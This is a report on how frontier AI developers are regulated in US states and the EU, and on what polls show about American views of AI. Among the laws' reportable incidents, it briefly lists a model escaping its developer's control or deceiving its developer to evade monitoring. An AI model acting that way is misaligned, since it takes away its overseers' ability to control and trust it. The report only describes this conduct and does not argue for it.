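# Public opinion, coalitions and the regulation of frontier AI developers

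## What rules do frontier AI developers face, and who makes them?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, analyse images and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that impose obligations on these companies because of the models they make, but the US Congress has not.

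### Which companies the laws cover

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that only five to ten American firms can afford it. The small number of firms makes the industry unusually easy to single out. A legislature worried about the most powerful models can write rules for only those companies, whereas one that wants to control the use of AI in hiring has to write rules for every employer in the state.

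A law on frontier AI needs a test that companies can apply to themselves. The usual test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. That number comes from an executive order President Biden issued in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The states reserve their heaviest duties for developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

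Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research ties the threshold of 10^26 training operations to dangerous abilities. Its supporters chose it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, but it became a less reliable proxy almost immediately. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Counting operations is also harder than it sounds, because someone has to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the law on the company, for instance on its yearly spending on AI research, and the revenue test goes some way towards that.

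In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, whose figures CSIS uses, estimated that only three models had passed 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5), and that about fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By that estimate, the American laws would apply to two companies. The real number is probably higher, because these are outside estimates and the laws also cover companies that have started a training run over 10^26.

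### What the laws require

The first state law on frontier AI developers was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which was signed in 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine 2025). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature 2025) centres on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

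A large developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for these risks, at what point it treats a model as dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. With each new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. Every three months or so, it must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses only internally. It must report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

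SB 53 mainly requires a developer to follow its own framework. The company decides what to promise in that framework, and the state sets no standard for how good it must be. Only the state attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm that just meets the law's $500 million threshold.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, has nearly the same definitions as California's law and the same framework duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amendments that finalized it in March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It will take effect on January 1, 2027, under the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines rise to $3 million for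 repeat violations. RAISE has no whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

The larger difference is that RAISE creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises New York's banks and insurers, and charges the developers for its running costs. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office to operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without going back to the legislature. An agency with its own staff, income and rule-making power can tighten a law over time. It can also start to put the interests of the companies it regulates first, a risk known as regulatory capture.

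Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law that adds an audit requirement. From 2028, large developers must hire independent auditors every year to check whether they keep to their frameworks. No other state requires this, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Supporters hope the three state laws will work as a national standard. That seems plausible for the frameworks, since a developer has little reason to write separate ones for other states.

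The European Union's AI Act covers more companies and more kinds of harm than the California and New York laws. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of general-purpose models trained with about 10^23 operations or more must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. From 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The Commission's AI Office can decide to place a smaller model in this upper tier, which solves part of the o1-mini problem. The Act's definition of serious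 incidents includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment. California and New York list only four kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; a loss of control that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

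European legislators left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. The code generally calls for outside evaluation of the most advanced models, but exempts developers whose model is similar to one already considered safe or who cannot find qualified evaluators.

The EU can fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same ceiling that Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives for breaches of the Act's labelling rules. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Enforcement has only just begun. The Commission's new team has 38 people, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information.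 Some concerned safety and security, and the Commission has not published who received them. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### Why there is no federal law

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. On December 2, 2026, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Existing federal arrangements are voluntary. A June 2026 presidential order lets companies give the government access to new models before release, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

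Federal statutes are hard to pass. The House of Representatives and the Senate must approve the same text, usually after a committee in each has approved it. The president must then sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house must vote to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. Certain budget bills are exempt from this rule. A bill that has not passed both houses by the end of a two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

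Political scientists call each of these stages a veto point, where one body can stop a measure. Veto points favour a bill's opponents, because supporters have to win at every stage and opponents need to win only once. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance at each of five stages, which are a committee and a floor vote in each house and then the president. If the chances were independent, it would become law about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). In practice they aren't independent, because a bill with wide support does better at every stage, but opponents still have the advantage. A company that dislikes a bill can focus on one committee chair, 41 senators or the White House, or simply wait, without having to change public opinion.

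Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills will therefore need at least four Republican votes and the signature of a Republican president.

The tilt towards inaction does not always help developers. California has a law in force, and New York and Illinois have laws on the way, so federal inaction leaves the states in charge. Companies that would prefer a single national rule need Congress to act, and they have to win at every stage of the legislative process.

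### Preemption

Such companies want Congress to pass a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can also forbid the states to regulate a subject at all. SB 53 includes a clause under which it does not apply wherever federal law preempts it. SB 53 itself preempts any rules that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

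Floor preemption is a milder version in which Congress sets a minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within five days. Full preemption would replace both California's 15-day deadline and New York's upcoming 72-hour deadline, giving developers in New York two more days to report. Floor preemption would shorten California's deadline to five days but leave New York's in place.

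Deadlines are easy to rank, but it's less clear how a court would compare a state law that requires yearly audits with a federal law that requires none but protects whistleblowers better. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists who decides which law is "more protective" as an open question. This matters in practice because a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the House, is rewriting it as a floor. President Trump has meanwhile tried to push back state AI laws without Congress, through an executive order and a legislative framework, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement to the same end. None of these is a statute, and whether they can displace state law at all is disputed.

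### Opinion, salience and coalitions

Public opinion here means what the people of a state or country think about a question, usually as measured by a survey. Salience is how much the question matters to them when they vote or judge a politician. People often hold opinions that don't affect their vote. Someone may tell a pollster that AI companies should have to test their models, then vote entirely on the price of groceries. A legislator who ignores that person's view of AI loses nothing. A coalition is a set of groups that support the same measure for different reasons. One formed behind the Illinois law, which passed with votes from both parties and backing from AI safety advocates and parts of the industry. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, while the trade group TechNet objected to the audits.

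Public opinion can shape the rules in several ways. Voters can elect different legislators or, in some states, pass a law themselves by ballot measure. Legislators may act earlier because they fear what voters will do. Organised groups can push for something that most people want only weakly. Customers and employees can also press a company directly, without a law.

The laws passed so far don't settle which of these has mattered. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that the ones that became law were modest and close to what the industry already did. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Legislators may have responded to a worried public and gone as far as the companies would accept. Or the companies may have accepted these duties in advance, with the public making little difference. Both explanations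 predict the same statutes, so telling them apart requires cases in which the public and the companies wanted different things.

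## What does the public think about AI and its developers?

Most of the evidence about what the public wants on AI comes from polls, in which a firm asks a thousand or more people the same questions and weights the answers to match the population. The usual margin of error for samples of that size, two to four percentage points, accounts for chance in who is selected but not for how the questions are worded. On AI, a change of wording can move the result by twenty points or more.

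### The American polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans about AI in September 2026. A researcher had just publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69% said they had followed the news of these calls, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

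The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. About half gave that answer for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Because people rated each aim separately, the poll provides little evidence of what they would give up for any of them.

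In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults conducted September 24 to 27, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Most respondents (86%) supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. The laws in California and New York do not require developers to meet such standards.

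CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, based on a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults taken from September 16 to 18. Quinnipiac found a similar split when it gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

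These views seem to predate the September news. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February. The regular Economist/YouGov poll put the share at 71% in mid-May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and 65% around June 1 (YouGov, 2026), and a YouGov poll in July put it at 63%. Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. The share saying "too fast" was the same in both polls, so the undecided seem to be mostly people who would otherwise call the pace about right.

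Pew has the longest trend. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share answering "more concerned" was 37% in November 2021 (when the question was worded slightly differently), 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023 and 52% in June 2026. Almost all of the rise came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The share has not risen since, but more specific expectations have continued to worsen. Pew found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose 11 points in a year to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than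 Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and was 53% in September.

### Trust in the companies and in the government

Americans have little confidence in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% trusted them not much or not at all, and only 3% trusted them a lot. In May, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults why the companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said the companies want more power and want to replace human workers, while smaller majorities said they want scientific and medical advances (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

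The public also has little confidence in the government's handling of AI. Two-thirds of the same CBS sample thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to make sure people use AI appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. On the same issue, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more and 21% the Republican Party, while 39% said neither could do a good job.

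Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In a poll of 1,002 voters the following May, 54% thought the industry should bear a great deal of responsibility and 51% thought the federal government should, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Some respondents may have meant that the industry should answer for its products rather than supervise itself, and the question doesn't separate the two. This might explain why people who distrust AI executives would still choose the industry. Younger voters were more likely than older ones to favour a slower pace, but also more inclined to leave oversight to the industry. In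 May, only 69% of them called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of voters aged 65 and over.

### Choosing between packages of rules

Polls usually cover one question at a time, but a real law combines several choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied such combinations with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025 the survey firm Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from its online panels, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read a short text on AI's benefits and dangers in that field.

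In one choice, government authorities would develop Proposal 1, which would regulate AI nationally and strengthen people's safety against AI harms. Technology firms would develop Proposal 2, which would regulate AI internationally and strengthen technological innovation in AI. The respondent picked one and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

We can't tell from a single choice why someone picked Proposal 1. They may care about safety, distrust technology firms or dislike international rules. But the survey software assigned the features at random, so across about 128,000 pairs, safety appeared as often with governments as with firms, and as often with national rules as with international ones. If people picked the safety proposals more often, the safety aim must have been the reason.

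Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen from a pair by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to about 56%. Proposals written by governments were about 3 points more likely to be chosen than those written by firms, and the same was true of international proposals compared with national ones. The 12-point difference somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in three out of seven pairs. Where the aims differed, a rough calculation puts safety ahead by about 61% to 39%, and by about 65% to 35% among Americans.

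That is a clear majority, but a smaller one than direct questions produce. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 80% of voters wanted regulation to put protecting the public first and 19% wanted it to put innovation first. Inattention probably explains part of the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg included a trick question that told people which answers to tick, and 39% of all respondents failed it. Inattentive answers push results towards an even split, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed. Some people probably also care less about safety when they have other features to weigh.

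The results differ widely between countries, which the averages don't show. The table gives the effect of each feature, in percentage points, on the chance that people choose a proposal. A minus sign means the feature made people less likely to choose it, and an asterisk marks an effect too small to tell apart from zero.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
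|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Chinese respondents had little preference between safety and innovation, but they had the strongest preference for government control and were the only ones to lean towards national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth from technology, and that Brazilians are more open to rules written by firms because their government is less able to regulate. These explanations are guesses made after the fact, because seven countries are too few to test them. The American indifference to international rules does match the Fox News poll of May 2026, in which 51% favoured coordinating with other countries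 and 49% preferred that the United States act alone.

The field of use mattered less. People preferred safety by a similar margin in all three fields, and support for international rules was highest for warfare. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between governments and firms. None of the three fields covers the training of frontier models, so these results may not apply to rules for frontier developers. Someone who wants the government to supervise police use of facial recognition may have no view on whether OpenAI should publish a safety framework.

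### Who holds these views

Before presenting the choices, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether AI requires regulation, on the same seven-point scale. The average was 5.3, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Support rose with age, education and income. After controlling for those factors, support did not differ between manual workers, skilled office workers, professionals and people outside the labour force. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to mean that most people, not only the workers most at risk, worry about jobs. But the categories are very broad, and a question about regulation in general may not capture a truck driver's worries.

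In Lundgren and Tallberg's pooled analysis of seven countries, left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulation, and little or none to which proposals people chose. They measured ideology by people's answers about income equality, public ownership and whether governments should provide for everyone, which is not the same as measuring party loyalty. This difference and the pooling of countries may explain why they found so little division when American Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points on whether AI is moving too fast. In a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, reported in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on which party people intended to vote for and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. A political divide may therefore follow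 party lines rather than economic ideology, and could open once parties take positions.

Social position made more difference. Lundgren and Tallberg compared an elite group of 1,632 respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 respondents who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points larger. Both gaps are large compared with the average effects, but the comparison was not planned before the data were collected, so it needs repeating. Legislators, officials and company executives come mostly from the group that puts less weight on safety, so policy could drift from majority opinion even without lobbying.

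### How much people care

Legislators weigh these opinions according to how important the issue is to voters. At the end of October 2023, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults to rate the importance of 15 issues. Regulating AI came 11th, below gun reform and immigration, and 27% called it a top priority, according to Axios' *Poll* (2023).

In the summer of 2026, far more voters still feared AI than considered it a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken for the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed it among their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI off their list.

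"Don't care" may be too harsh a reading. Being among the two issues a person names is a demanding test when AI must compete with prices and health care, and a person may fear an outcome without believing that any candidate can prevent it. Less demanding questions give higher figures. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The three pollsters asked different questions of different populations, so comparing their figures cannot establish whether salience has risen. Polls on AI have mostly measured what people think of it, and much less often how much it matters to them.

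### How wording changes the answer

Poll results on whether AI will cause human extinction can depend heavily on the question's wording. In The Argument's poll, 27% called extinction by AI likely. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which Public First conducted between September 13 and 15, offered graded answers. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were "concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, which includes people who think the chance is small but real. Some of the increase between June and September may be a real response to the news, but wording probably explains most of the gap between 27% and 73%.

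Support for halting AI development also depends on which options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, only 30% chose to stop. Supporters and opponents of a pause can therefore both cite an accurate poll result in their favor.

Polls commissioned by campaigners need extra care because the client has an interest in the wording. In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and 70% agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence comes from a public statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. It makes a poor poll question because it assumes the risk is real, places it beside two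 widely recognised dangers, and mentions no cost or competing priority. Morning Consult's question three months later was neutral, listing AI regulation among 15 items, and produced the 27% who called it a top priority. The two questions also differ in subject, so tone cannot explain the whole 43-point gap, but a legislator who saw only the 70% would badly misjudge voters' priorities.

Comparing answers within one questionnaire is safer than relying on the level of any single figure. AP-NORC's respondents were much more likely to call human control very important than competing with China, and that gap is more informative than the exact share for either.

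### Knowledge and persuasion

Most people know little about AI and its developers. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three easy multiple-choice questions, and only 23% of respondents got all three right. In one, respondents had to pick the company known for developing AI from Anthropic, a shipping line, a mining company and an insurer. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The resulting report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), also describes public understanding as broad but shallow.

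In the seven-country data, people who got all three knowledge questions right supported regulation more strongly, by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale after allowing for education and income. They favoured safety over innovation by about the same margin as everyone else. Fewer people also appear to be undecided about AI. In polls that Research!America ran with Zogby Analytics over several years, the share answering "not sure" about its risks and benefits fell from 15–17% to around 9%.

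People who know little about a subject can still change their opinions when they hear an argument. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and Kestin gave counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of human power, if companies were left largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

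This is weak evidence about the general public. The audience chose to attend a talk on extinction and started with far higher estimates than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the speaker is one of the paper's two authors. The pattern by familiarity is consistent with newcomers not holding their views firmly, in which case an equally good speaker on the other side might well move them back.

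Question order gives some evidence of how firmly people hold these views. Lundgren and Tallberg shuffled the order of the workplace, policing and warfare sets. The preference for safety over innovation stayed much the same wherever a set appeared, but the preference for government over firms changed. Compared with the first set a person saw, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. The average was only about 3 points, so people must have started with hardly any preference. Respondents seem to have wanted safety before they took the survey, while many worked out their view on who should write the rules as they answered.

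### Would people say yes to any safeguard?

A sceptic could explain most of these majorities without concluding that the public has specific policy preferences. "Guardrails" and "safety standards" sound good and are easy to endorse in a survey. Quinnipiac found that 91% think it is important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, which suggests that the question doesn't touch on anything people disagree about. In the seven-country experiment, people mildly approved of every proposal. Even the least popular package, innovation rules written by firms at the national level, scored about 4.5 out of 7, against about 4.8 for the most popular. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. A person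 can consistently believe both, but a tendency to agree with any survey statement would produce the same result.

The clause "even if it slows down AI development" doesn't fully answer the sceptic either. It is meant to present a drawback, but about two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and for them slower development is a benefit.

Questions that force a choice are better evidence that respondents aren't simply agreeing with every proposal. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety against 23%. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten preferred a careful approach over rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to reject one proposal in each pair, and they rejected innovation proposals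 more often. Respondents also withhold support when they have doubts. Americans split evenly over international coordination, and fewer than half backed a pause.

The preference for safety over speed looks real, at least in the richer democracies, but opinion is much less settled on who should enforce it and through what kind of law. These surveys have not tested a downside that respondents would bear themselves, such as a more expensive service or a delayed medical treatment. The polls suggest that legislators can fairly safely vote for rules on frontier developers, but they are much weaker evidence that voting against such rules would lose an election.

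## When does a large public prevail over a few powerful firms?

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, yet the laws passed so far require little of developers beyond what the largest already did. Economists and political scientists have spent about sixty years explaining why a majority can fail to get what it wants. Much of their work starts from the difference between concentrated interests, where a few people or firms each have a lot at stake, and diffuse interests, where very many people each have a little at stake.

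### Why five firms can outweigh 200 million people

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that, contrary to a common assumption, people in a large group usually won't act together to pursue a shared interest, even if they all agree on the goal and behave rationally.

Suppose a rule would cost five AI developers $400 million each and be worth $20 to each of 200 million adults. The country would gain, because the benefits total $4 billion and the costs $2 billion. Suppose also that $10 million of campaigning, on either side, shifts the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points. One firm could pay for the entire campaign against the rule and expect to save $20 million (5% of $400 million), so it would come out ahead even if the other four firms gave nothing.

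A $10 million campaign is a much better bargain for the public, because 5% of $4 billion is $200 million. But no individual has a reason to pay for it. An adult who gives $20 raises the rule's chances by one in ten million. That is worth $400 to the public as a whole but only 0.0002 cents to the giver, who will benefit from the rule anyway if other people pay. Reaching people also costs money. Mailing one letter to each of 200 million adults at 50 cents apiece would cost $100 million, while five firms can agree on a plan in one call.

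Even people who fear that AI will kill them would gain little individually from donating. If the rule cut each adult's risk of death by one in a thousand, and we value a life at $10 million, it would be worth $10,000 to each of them. A $20 donation would still return only a tenth of a cent to the donor.

Olson found that large groups organise when they offer members something that outsiders can't have. The American Medical Association helped its members defend malpractice suits and sent them a journal they needed, and he saw its political power as a by-product of those services. On this account, a union or professional body that takes up AI has an advantage over a new campaign group, because its members joined for other reasons and already pay dues. Olson conceded that his theory is of little use for studying religious and philanthropic organisations. People who campaign against human extinction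 may have more in common with those than with a trade association, so the theory explains why there are few such campaigners better than it explains why some people campaign at all.

Olson thought that single industries have disproportionate power over questions that mainly concern themselves, but that business as a whole does not, because it has as much trouble organising as any other large group. By this reasoning, frontier developers should have the most influence on narrow matters, such as the wording of an incident-reporting duty, and less on questions that affect the rest of the economy, including the many companies that buy their models and may want someone to check them.

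### What an industry can gain from its regulators

Olson's argument explains why firms can block a rule. The economist George Stigler went further and argued that firms often want regulation. He had earlier studied electricity companies with Claire Friedland and, according to ProMarket (2022), they found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler proposed that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. This became known as the theory of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase does not appear in the article.

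Companies lack the state's power to tax, forbid and compel, but an industry can use that power to get subsidies, hold back substitutes for its product, fix prices or keep out new competitors. Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would seek control over entry, because newcomers would otherwise share its gains. Political parties can supply these favours in return for the votes and money they need. A legislator who turns down ten industries makes ten determined opponents, while most of the voters spared the cost will never hear of it.

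Stigler's tests gave the theory only partial support. In one, he examined when American states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to dentists. He expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing earlier, but more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he acknowledged that the results were not robust. In the other, he examined state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. States set looser limits where trucks threatened railways less, as the theory predicts, but also where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. That pattern looks more like a contest between several interests than the capture of the state by one.

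Stigler's theory also allows for a majority to beat an industry if it cares enough. He wrote that the political system carries out the strongly felt preferences of majorities, and many of those of minorities, but tends to "disregard the lesser preferences of majorities and minorities". On AI, his answer therefore depends on how much the public cares about the issue, which the polls have seldom measured.

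An early worry about AI policy was that large companies would capture their regulators. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to Congress that it create an agency to oversee powerful models. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) describes the opposition to such ideas. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the British Parliament against a government-protected cartel. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration and rarely agrees with Andreessen Horowitz, warned that big companies could use their wealth to influence regulators.

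The laws that followed do not fit Stigler's main prediction. None of the three American state laws limits the number of frontier developers, and New York's disclosure statement, the nearest thing to a licence, is a filing requirement. A milder version of the theory fits better. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that even useful safety rules can favour large firms, because compliance has high fixed costs. After the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, many smaller banks closed or were sold. If compliance with an AI law cost $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, and one with $500 million would spend 4%. The state laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from their heaviest duties, so the burden would be greatest, relative to revenue, for companies just above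 that threshold.

Regulators may also depend on the industry for their knowledge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 40 federal consultations on AI, using software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This counts against the idea that companies swamp officials with technical material through public comments, but it is little evidence about private meetings or whose comments officials act on. Some earlier research on other kinds of federal rules found that agencies give extra weight to well-resourced commenters, especially businesses.

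### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory was much too simple. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test it against what the agencies did. The resulting book sorts regulation by whether its costs and its benefits each fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book (DeLong, 1982), gives Wilson's names for the four combinations. The examples below come from AI policy.

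| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: developers must pay publishers for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: developers must test models and report incidents |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: taxpayers subsidise data centres | Majoritarian politics: a long halt to AI that also delays useful products |

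Safety rules for frontier developers are an example of what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of firms pay and everyone gets a little more safety. Olson's reasoning suggests that such rules should rarely pass, yet governments have passed many, including rules on clean air and workplace safety. Wilson argued that these rules need someone to take up the cause on behalf of people who won't organise for themselves.

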